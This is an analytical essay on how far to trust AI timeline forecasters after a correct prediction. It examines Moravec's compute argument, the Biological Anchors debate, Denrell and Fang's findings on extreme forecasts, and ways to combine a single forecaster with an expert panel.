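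Yudkowsky objects to comparing AI with the brain at all. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict when human-level AI will arrive by asking when computers will be able to draw 20 watts. This is obviously absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that we miss the absurdity of comparing it only because we don't know the details. In his view, the computing power an AI needs depends on how much researchers know about building minds, which nobody can graph.

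In Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long review of the debate, Holden Karnofsky answers that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had systematically improved as it used more power and had begun to show insect-like abilities at around an insect's level of power. He thinks computation has properties like these. This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend on the forecaster showing that more computing keeps producing better AI. The comparison with the brain then only suggests roughly how much computing might be enough.

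Whether software follows hardware depends partly on how we measure it. Paul Christiano compared modern chess programs with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the win to less than a thousandth. Hardware looks far more important by this measure. But a faster machine alone could not bring an old program up to the level of 2015, so software looks far more important if we measure what it takes to reach that level.

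Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argues that hardware still drives progress in algorithms. The computing available to AI researchers has grown by many factors of ten, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few, and they tend to develop new approaches once they have machines powerful enough to try them on. Later research partly supports him. A University of Chicago team surveyed past algorithmic advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that the biggest ones had taken large amounts of computing to develop and validate. In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the research group MIT FutureTech reports that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as computing grows, and that less than a tenth came from innovations that help equally at every scale.

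These findings fit Moravec's claim that AI improves about as fast as researchers get faster machines. They don't show that faster machines are enough for AI to reach human level, the part of the claim that a predicted date depends on.

### Right dates for wrong reasons

Moravec's forecast of 2028 shows how badly reasoning can fail and still produce a good date. In 1988 he expected human equivalence in a personal computer costing about $1,000. Suppose it instead arrives around 2030 in a data centre that cost $10 billion (an illustrative figure), ten million times what he assumed. At the prices he projected, $10 billion would already have bought his ten trillion operations per second in 1995, so assuming such low spending made his date 35 years later than it would otherwise have been.

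If the date still turns out right, another error must have made it 35 years too early. On the same price line, $10 billion buys 10^20 operations per second in 2030, so he would also have needed to underestimate the necessary computing power by a factor of ten million. The two errors cancel exactly, so a scorer who checked only the year would miss both.

Most of the missing computation goes into training, when a neural network learns from data. Training GPT-3, which was far from human level, took about 10^23 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A computer with the power Moravec attributed to the brain would need more than 300 years to do that many. Once trained, though, GPT-3 could run on a machine perhaps ten times as powerful as an ordinary desktop computer.

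Moravec's estimate may therefore be reasonable for running a humanlike mind but far too low for creating one. People need training too. Childhood and adolescence last about a billion seconds, and a brain with the capacity Moravec estimated would perform 10^22 operations in that time. Today's developers don't want to wait that long, so they use enormous numbers of chips at once to finish training in months.

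A right date is only weak evidence that the links behind it are sound. If two links each contain an independent random error with a standard deviation of ten years (a factor of a hundred on Moravec's line), the combined standard deviation is about 14 years, and the forecast still has a 28% chance of landing within five years of the truth. The skilled forecast in the base example had a standard deviation of 6 years and a 60% chance. A right date therefore favours the sound chain over the broken one by a factor of only about 2.

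We can get much stronger evidence by checking each step of the argument separately. Moravec was right about the price of computing. He also expected owners of expensive computers to have better uses for them than running the first humanlike machine. If human-level AI is first built in data centres, he was wrong about who would pay for it, even if it arrives in 2028.

### The quarrel over Biological Anchors

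A mostly sound chain of reasoning can also produce a bad date, and people now disagree about whether this happened with Ajeya Cotra's forecast. In 2020, as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, she wrote a report, usually called Biological Anchors, on when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI would probably have to be about as capable as a person. She gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100.

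Unlike Moravec, Cotra estimated the computation needed for training. She didn't know the right figure, so she weighted six estimates, which she called anchors. The smallest is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the largest is the computation all animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. For the largest, she treated every animal as a nematode worm because other animals add little to the total. Three more anchors are based on training neural networks about as powerful as the brain. They differ in how long a network must run before its performance can be judged, from minutes to years. The last anchor treats the human genome as a network's adjustable settings.

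Cotra then asked when somebody could afford that much computation. The table simplifies this step. It starts from GPT-3's 10^23 operations in 2020 and lets effective compute (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it) grow at two constant rates. Cotra expected the slower rate, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, has since measured the faster one.

| Anchor | Training operations | Cotra's weight | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
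|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human childhood | 10^24 | 5% | 2022 | 2021 |
| Neural network, minutes | 10^30 | 20% | 2033 | 2027 |
| Neural network, hours | 10^33 | 30% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, years | 10^36 | 15% | 2043 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

(The listed weights add up to 90%.) Cotra's own dates were later than those in the fourth column, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. No one could keep up the faster rate indefinitely, since spending would eventually reach the limits of the economy.

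Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concedes that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, but gives Cotra's framework a great deal of credit. She expected progress to come from more computing and to be smooth enough to measure, and so far both expectations have held. She was also close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast the price of computing would fall.

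Alexander blames one parameter, algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, and the measured figure is about 200%. This difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from smaller errors in the same direction, such as ignoring that companies would run each training session for longer. Alexander takes these comparisons from John Crox, who in 2025 checked the researcher Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which brought the median forward to 2043. When Crox put Epoch's figures into this version, the median became 2030.

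Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this parameter, and she relied mainly on a single paper, which tracked six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019. Over that period, the computation needed to match the first program's performance halved every 16 months. She thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, so she used a halving time of two to three years.

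The adjustment made an existing error worse. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of only about 70% a year. The larger problem was that image recognition had become an easy task, and later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, with halving times of about six, seven and a half, and eight months.

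A sensitivity test can miss such a problem if it changes several inputs together. In his 2022 review, Alexander used Cotra's spreadsheet to test his own assumptions. He sped up algorithmic progress, slowed spending, economic growth and the fall in chip prices, and changed the weights. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But his faster algorithms pulled the date forward while most of his other changes pushed it back. If he had changed one input at a time, he would have seen how much the date depended on each. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra had also entered algorithmic progress and the fall in chip prices as single values instead of ranges, which made the model too confident.

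A critic on LessWrong rejects Alexander's partial defence. The critic thinks the hard part of the problem was estimating how much computation human-level AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. In the critic's view, averaging several guesses helps only if the method that produced them is grounded in reality, and Cotra should have realised hers wasn't when she got a total made up almost entirely of nematodes. Alexander observes that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so using only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The critic compares this to defending an economist whose forecasts include the end of the world and a gift from aliens because the two average out.

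Alexander blames the speed of progress, while his critic blames Cotra's estimate of how much compute was needed. The table suggests that Alexander is right about what moved the date. For the middle anchors, changing the growth rate brings the date forward by eight years. At the measured rate, a thousandfold error in the anchor shifts the date by only about three years.

But the critic is right that nobody has confirmed the anchors. We will know how much computation human-level AI takes only when somebody builds it, and so far we can rule out little more than the lowest figures. The childhood anchor has already failed, because developers have gone well past 10^24 operations without reaching human-level AI. The highest anchor may not be a safe upper limit. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* points out that evolution's total is an upper limit only if researchers can specify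 a set of possible designs that includes a successful one and is small enough to search, and nobody knows how to do that. Alexander himself allows that "maybe it was just good luck" that the average came out well.

Some of Cotra's other inputs had little to do with AI. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays an observation from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, about how she estimated the efficiency of 2020's algorithms compared with the brain. Her comparisons included dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of them would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later, so they don't measure how far AI research has progressed.

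The critic and Alexander also disagree about test-time compute, which means letting a model do more work on each question before it answers. Developers began to use it heavily around 2024, and AI progress sped up. The critic sees it as the kind of new approach that Yudkowsky had warned would upset Cotra's extrapolation. Alexander thinks it was too small a change to count as the revolution Yudkowsky seemed to expect, and that it affected something Cotra wasn't measuring. Yudkowsky never said how large a change would count, so neither side can prove the other wrong.

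The critic's last argument is that results are what matter, and that Yudkowsky did better than Cotra. If human-level AI arrives by 2031, Cotra will have given it only about a 10% chance, and anyone who gave it 50% will have beaten her by a factor of 5. But Yudkowsky declined to publish probabilities, because he considers it harmful to name particular years. He said only that he seemed to expect it well before 2050. He did offer the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He leaned in what now looks like the right direction, but we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from that. And if human-level AI takes until 2045, Cotra's forecast will look quite good.

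### How much credit the argument deserves

The compute argument is strongest when judged apart from its dates. These forecasters expected growing computer power to drive progress in AI when many capable people thought it would take deep insight into how minds work. Gwern Branwen was one of the doubters until GPT-3 changed his mind. Even in 2022, two years after GPT-3, Alexander thought it sounded absurd that a company might spend a billion dollars on training one AI. He also cut Cotra's ceiling on spending from 1% of national income to 0.1%. He now says she more or less predicted the boom in data centres, and calls that an impressive achievement. A forecaster deserves real credit for a correct prediction that an informed and friendly reader found hard to believe.

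We can also test this claim far more often than a date, because each time developers train a larger model, they find out whether it is better. The results are related, but even counted as a single trial they provide some evidence. If believers in computing power thought steady improvement with scale was 80% likely, and doubters thought it was 20% likely (illustrative figures), the improvement since then multiplies the odds in favour of the believers' view by 4. Each author's share of this credit depends on when they wrote. Moravec made the claim decades before anyone could test it at scale, and Cotra made it in the year GPT-3 came out.

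The best case against the argument is that it allowed almost any date. Forecasters in the pool used it to reach dates from 1988 to 2040, and Moravec's own dates covered that whole range. If we spread the argument's probability evenly over those 52 years, any particular decade gets 10/52, or about 19%. The chance hit rate in the base example is 20%, so the likelihood ratio for a hit is about 1. On this calculation, an arrival in 2028 would be no evidence about whether the argument can date human-level AI, however many of its users had predicted a year close to that.

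Alexander's 2022 review illustrates the problem with a joke. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and that ships keep getting bigger, so he calculates when a ship will be as large as the Moon. With some convenient rounding, he gets 2052, the same as Cotra's median. Yudkowsky has a more serious suspicion, based on Platt's law, an old rule that people always put strong AI thirty years in the future. Cotra's median was 32 years away when she published it. Four of her six anchors also gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though the largest was 10^17 times the smallest.

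Exponential growth is a less suspicious explanation for that agreement. When effective compute multiplies every year, even a huge disagreement about the amount needed becomes a modest disagreement about the date. In the table, the full range of anchors spans only 30 years at the slower rate and 16 at the faster one. Exponential growth helps forecasters only if they have the growth rate right, which is what Cotra got wrong.

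Defenders can also say that the 52-year spread is unfair because it includes crude early attempts. Since 1985, most forecasters using the compute argument have named dates between the 2020s and 2040. This narrowing partly reflects better methods, such as Cotra's allowance for training, but the range would have narrowed somewhat anyway because later forecasters could not choose years that had already passed, such as 1988.

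The argument therefore deserves a fair amount of credit for identifying what drives progress, but almost none so far for predicting when it will reach human level. Crox's date of 2030 doesn't change this. He got it by putting the growth rates of the early 2020s into a model from 2023, and Alexander remarks that it "matches the current vibes". If human-level AI arrives in 2030, a forecast made in 2025 will have been correct, but Cotra's median will still have been 22 years too late.

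## Deciding how far to trust the forecaster next time

The credit a forecaster has earned matters when he predicts another date and somebody has to decide whether to act on it. In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that a housing bust and a nasty recession were coming. He sounded like a crank then, but within two years he was famous. Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, looked at his later predictions. In January 2009 Roubini expected oil to stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March he expected the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600 that year, but it closed the year above 1,115.

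Keohane picked these misses to make a point, so they are no fairer a sample than the famous hit. But he was writing about a study that compared the full records of dozens of economists, and its result reflects worse on forecasters like Roubini than a few bad calls would.

### When a bold hit is a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Forecasters work from information that is partly noise. A careful forecaster discounts startling news, because extreme outcomes are rare and the news is probably exaggerated. A forecaster who overreacts takes it at face value and so makes many more extreme predictions. Most of these fail, but this forecaster still correctly predicts more extreme events than the careful one does.

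A small model shows how strong this effect can be. (The model is a simplified illustration, with invented numbers.) Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each forecaster sees the true outcome plus a random error of the same typical size. The best forecast is then

signal × variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of errors) = signal × ½

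The careful forecaster halves what he sees, and the overreactor doesn't. A third forecaster is careful and also has much better information, with an error variance of 0.1 instead of 1. If an outcome above 2 counts as extreme, 228 of 10,000 outcomes will be extreme, and the three will do about this well:

| Forecaster | Extreme predictions | Correct ones | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, noisy information | 23 | 14 | 0.71 |
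| Overreacts to equally noisy information | 786 | 145 | 1.00 |
| Careful, much better information | 180 | 142 | 0.30 |

The overreactor gets ten times as many extreme hits as the careful forecaster with equally good information, even though his typical error is about 40% larger. If those were the only two kinds of forecaster, someone who thought a forecaster equally likely to be either should respond to an extreme hit by lowering the chance that he is the careful one from 50% to about 9%.

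The third forecaster, the well-informed one, is by far the best of the three and the overreactor is the worst, but they get almost exactly the same number of extreme hits. We can distinguish them by their false alarms instead, because the well-informed forecaster has 38 and the overreactor has 641.

Denrell and Fang then checked real forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's survey of roughly 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. They called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction, and counted how often each economist had correctly predicted such outcomes. Economists who did well on extreme outcomes tended to do badly overall. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, missed by an average of 41.5% across all his forecasts, compared with 17.4% for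 the others.

Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came first in the last round by predicting high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. He had visited a Californian company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and decided that people must have money to spend. In the two rounds before that he had finished 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Two lab experiments by Denrell and Fang agreed with the model. The participants who made wild predictions that came true were, on average, the worst forecasters.

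A critic on the investors' blog Daily Speculations complained that three years of data was too little, and that the measure would tend to produce such a result by chance. He reports a correlation of 0.53 between economists' success with extreme outcomes and their average error. The size of the effect is uncertain, because with 50 independent forecasters the margin of error would put the correlation between about 0.3 and 0.7, and one analyst with an error of 41.5% could account for a good part of it. The second complaint is closer to a restatement of the finding. The measure favours people who make bold predictions all the time because it looks only at the occasions when something extreme happened, but the public does the same when it chooses which forecasters to believe.

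*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that even the best possible forecasts will look bad if we judge them only on extreme events that are hard to foresee. In the model above, the overreactor predicted 64% of the extreme outcomes and the careful forecaster predicted 6%, so anyone who judged them only on those outcomes would wrongly choose the overreactor.

### Perfect records

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone overreacts. In some kinds of work, early success makes later success more likely. For example, a song that gets into the charts gets played more, which keeps it there. The most extreme results then come mainly from settings where early luck was decisive, so the people at the very top may be less able than those just below them.

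Suppose, for illustration, that half of all people do work where ten results are independent, and the other half do work where the first result decides the remaining nine. Skilled people succeed 70% of the time and everyone else 50%. Nine successes out of ten can only happen in the first kind of work, and a skilled person is about 12 times as likely as anyone else to have that record. A perfect record is only about 1.5 times as likely for a skilled person, because it nearly always comes from the second kind of work, where one lucky start is enough.

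*A normative theory of luck* contrasts this with an older model in which the most successful people are those who took the biggest risks. Ability levels off among the top performers in that model, but it can fall in Denrell and Liu's. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) similarly found that when people have to survive repeated rounds of selection, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later decline, even if skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

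A forecaster who gets noticed early sells books and receives invitations, and these get him noticed again. The accuracy of an AI forecast doesn't build on itself this way, since a good interview with Kurzweil won't make human-level AI arrive any sooner. So the difference in fame between a very famous forecaster and a moderately well-known one is very weak evidence of which of them knows more.

### Was 2030 a bold guess?

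Denrell and Fang's result is a reason to be wary of forecasters who stray far from the consensus, so we need to know whether Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg did. We can apply Denrell and Fang's 20% threshold to the number of years ahead that each of them forecast.

Whether a forecast counts as extreme depends on the comparison group. Kurzweil's 30-year forecast was only 6% shorter than the median for futurists who wrote before 2000, but 70% shorter than the average at his Stanford conference. Legg's 19-year forecast was 21% shorter than the median for AGI researchers who made public forecasts, which barely counts as extreme, but 39% shorter than the median in the 2009 conference poll.

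Moravec was bold in predicting a late date. In 1988 he looked 40 years ahead, a third further than the median forecast in AI Impacts' set. If he had been overreacting to exciting news about AI, we would expect his date to be earlier than other people's.

An overreactor should also change his mind often, since new information keeps coming and much of it is noise. Kurzweil and Legg have barely moved their dates in decades, even as AI disappointed almost everyone at some times and amazed them at others. That makes them very unlike Sohn with his jeans. It doesn't prove that they judged the evidence well, because a stubborn person's date would be just as steady.

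The warning fits the rest of Kurzweil's predictions much better. He made many bold ones about 2019, and Armstrong's volunteers thought most of them had failed. Trusting Kurzweil on medicine or virtual reality because of his 2029 prediction would be the mistake Denrell and Fang describe. Legg has made far fewer bold predictions, so their result applies less to him.

Denrell points out that people who thought Elvis Presley or the Beatles unlikely to succeed were probably being sensible, given what anyone could know at the time. Somebody who in 1999 put human-level AI a century away may also have reasoned well and turned out wrong. We should count the error against him only as much as our likelihood ratio justifies.

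### Panels that were too slow

Denrell recommends listening to people with "decent but not exceptional" records. On AI, that advice would have worked badly so far.

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several standard tests. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the forecasters had expected the best system to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, but it solved about 50%.

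In a larger test, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in 2022 for a tournament on threats to humanity that also included questions about AI. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checked the forecasts whose outcomes were known by then. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

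The Olympiad result alone favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of nearly four. The four AI questions all depended on how fast language models improved, so we should treat them as little more than one trial. The participants expected too much progress on clean hydrogen and on removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about all technology. A forecaster can also underestimate progress on mathematics tests without underestimating progress towards human-level AI, because a system can win medals and still be unable to do most jobs.

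The tournament also asked about risks many decades away. The institute found hardly any relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on these long-term risks. Over three years, the people who worried most about AI were about as accurate as those who worried least, so their track records give us little help in deciding whose long-term view to adopt.

Experts' long-range forecasts have also changed abruptly. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. A 13-year shift in one year suggests that the earlier date deserved less trust than its large sample implied.

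In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported newer dates from a panel it surveys regularly. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

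A reader who stops relying on forecasters famous for a correct prediction and follows the panel instead takes on a different risk. The panel's members have no such fame to distort our view of them, but their AI forecasts have repeatedly been wrong in the same direction.

### How much to defer to Yudkowsky

By 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky was saying that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Many readers gave his opinion a lot of weight because he had taken the danger seriously long before most researchers did. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford argued that these readers should be more cautious, because Yudkowsky's record of dramatic predictions was mixed at best.

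Garfinkel went back to Yudkowsky's early writing. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 at the latest and to wipe out humanity by default. In about 2001, he thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a single project might get far ahead of the rest of the world without much computing power. Garfinkel thought AI development since then had looked more gradual and had depended much more on computing power.

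Defenders replied that Yudkowsky had been about 20 when he made the first of these predictions, as Garfinkel had acknowledged, and that he had since disowned his early views. They also complained that Garfinkel had gathered the failures and left out the successes. After DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any human in 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position in their debate than his own position was.

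The complaint that Garfinkel selected misses is fair, but he was trying to correct an impression that rested on selected hits, and knowing about the misses helps with that. The forecaster's youth at the time is a weaker defence than it looks. We can reasonably discount what somebody believed at 20 if he has changed the way he reasons. But if his early predictions failed because he expected one technology to transform everything suddenly, and he bases his current forecast on the same expectation, those failures still count against that forecast. They should count as roughly one failure, though, because they share a cause.

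Yudkowsky has also published hundreds of thousands of words explaining his reasons. Readers need to rely on his record only for the judgements they can't check themselves. Most of us can't check very much, so in practice his record matters a lot.

### A forecaster tested after his success

Daniel Kokotajlo is a better test case than most forecasters because he became known for one set of predictions and then published another. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the next five years of AI. He expected chatbots to become popular, companies to spend heavily on ever larger models, and programmers to get better results from the models by having them work through problems in steps.

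When Scott Alexander introduced the AI 2027 scenario on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his earlier story, then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that America would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that an AI would learn to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

Alexander isn't a neutral judge, since he helped write AI 2027. A stricter judge would focus more on the political predictions. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to become so effective, and censorship so thorough, that the internet would split into territories with different ideologies. This has come true much less clearly than his predictions about technology. If we group his predictions by what they depend on, he has one impressive hit on language models and at least one probable miss on how society would react to them. At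 the base example's rates, the hit and the miss together multiply the odds that he is skilled by 1.5.

Judging the hit by base rates probably gives the forecaster too little credit. Very few people made forecasts this specific in 2021, and most of those who did expected less. Steinhardt's 2021 forecasters were off by a factor of four on the mathematics problems after only twelve months.

Readers of AI 2027 had already heard of Kokotajlo when it came out in April 2025, so its results can't be why they noticed him. Its predictions did moderately well in the first year, with progress at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace by his and Lifland's own grading. The scenario has AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% to 75% of the predicted pace, that would take about 31 to 35 months, which moves the date to between autumn 2027 and March 2028.

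His next forecast after a famous success was somewhat too fast. Denrell and Fang would lead us to expect an error in that direction, but it is small compared with the panels' errors in the other direction. It is reasonable to give him more weight than an unknown forecaster on how AI systems will develop over the next year or two, but we have much less reason to trust him on what governments will do about them.

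### Combining the forecaster with a panel

Suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2029, as a program that can do any desk job. Suppose also that a forecaster who had predicted that year now says robots will be able to do most manual work by 2035, while a panel of experts says 2050. How far should we move from the panel's date towards his?

If he has skill, we use his forecast. If he was only lucky, his forecast tells us nothing and we use the panel's. With w for the probability that he has skill,

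combined forecast = w × his forecast + (1 − w) × the panel's forecast

In the base example, a hit raised the probability of skill from 5% to 14%. The combined date is then 0.14 × 2035 + 0.86 × 2050, or about 2048. Before the hit it was about 2049, so the hit moved our estimate earlier by a little over a year.

Combining probabilities is better than averaging two dates, because an average date doesn't show how unsure everybody is. For example, if the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the robots will arrive by 2035 and the panel gives 15%, those are the two figures to combine.

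| Probability of skill | Combined date | Chance of arrival by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2050 | 15% |
| 5% | 2049 | 17% |
| 14% | 2048 | 20% |
| 30% | 2045 or 2046 | 26% |
| 50% | 2042 or 2043 | 33% |
| 75% | 2039 | 41% |

Suppose a government can spend $25 million on retraining warehouse workers, which will save it $100 million if the robots arrive by 2035 and nothing if they don't. The programme is worth funding if the chance of arrival is above 25%. If the probability that the forecaster is skilled is 14%, the chance of arrival is only 20%, so the government should not fund the programme. If that probability is 50%, the chance of arrival is almost 33%, and the government should fund it. The decision changes when the probability of skill reaches about 29%.

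So it matters a great deal whether a reader ends up at 14% or at 50%. To reach 50% after the same hit, he must start from a prior of 25%, and some forecasters may deserve a higher prior than others. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence, measured before a tournament began, consistently predicted participants' accuracy. But many of the forecasters who were wrong about AI were also extremely intelligent, so a test score would raise the prior for most of the pool of forecasters.

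Often the forecaster's estimate doesn't change the decision. The panel's 15% estimate would be enough to justify a $10 million programme, while even the forecaster's 50% wouldn't justify one costing $60 million. Checking for this first could save a month of arguing about his record.

The government also needs to consider the panel's record. If its members have underestimated progress in robotics as much as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts underestimated progress in mathematics, the government might raise their 15% to 30%. (This is again a guess, because we can't work out from benchmark results how much to adjust a date for robots.) The programme would then be worth funding even without the forecaster. In this example, correcting the panel changes the estimate by 15 percentage points, and adding the forecaster at 14% changes it by about five.

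The formula favors the forecaster by giving the panel no weight if he has skill, although a skilled forecaster can still be off by several years and the panel may know things that he doesn't. It can also give him too little weight. If he has published his reasons and they hold up, we should act on those reasons, which may deserve far more weight than 14%.

### Making the next hit easier to judge

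Much of the difficulty in judging the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg comes from having to reconstruct, decades later, what they and everyone else were saying. People who make forecasts now, or plan to rely on them, can avoid most of this work.

1. Record the forecast where the forecaster can't edit it, with a definition, a deadline and a probability. Kurzweil's bet does this well except for the probability.
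2. Keep the complete list as it grows, false alarms included. Roubini's calls on oil and shares belong on the same list as his call on the recession.
3. Ask other people the same question on the same day. Their answers give a baseline that nobody can adjust afterwards, so we don't have to guess at the chance hit rate. If the Stanford conference had kept a record of its members' dates, we wouldn't have to rely on Kurzweil's memory of them.
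4. Limit the trust to the subject of the hit, and decide what that subject is before asking for the next forecast.

The last of these would change the robot example. The forecaster earned his 14% weight by predicting when a program would be able to do desk work, but robots also depend on motors, batteries and factories. If we give even odds that whatever he knew about software also applies to robots, his weight falls to 7%, and the combined date goes back to 2049. Even Moravec, who knew more about robots than almost anyone, predicted household robots too early.
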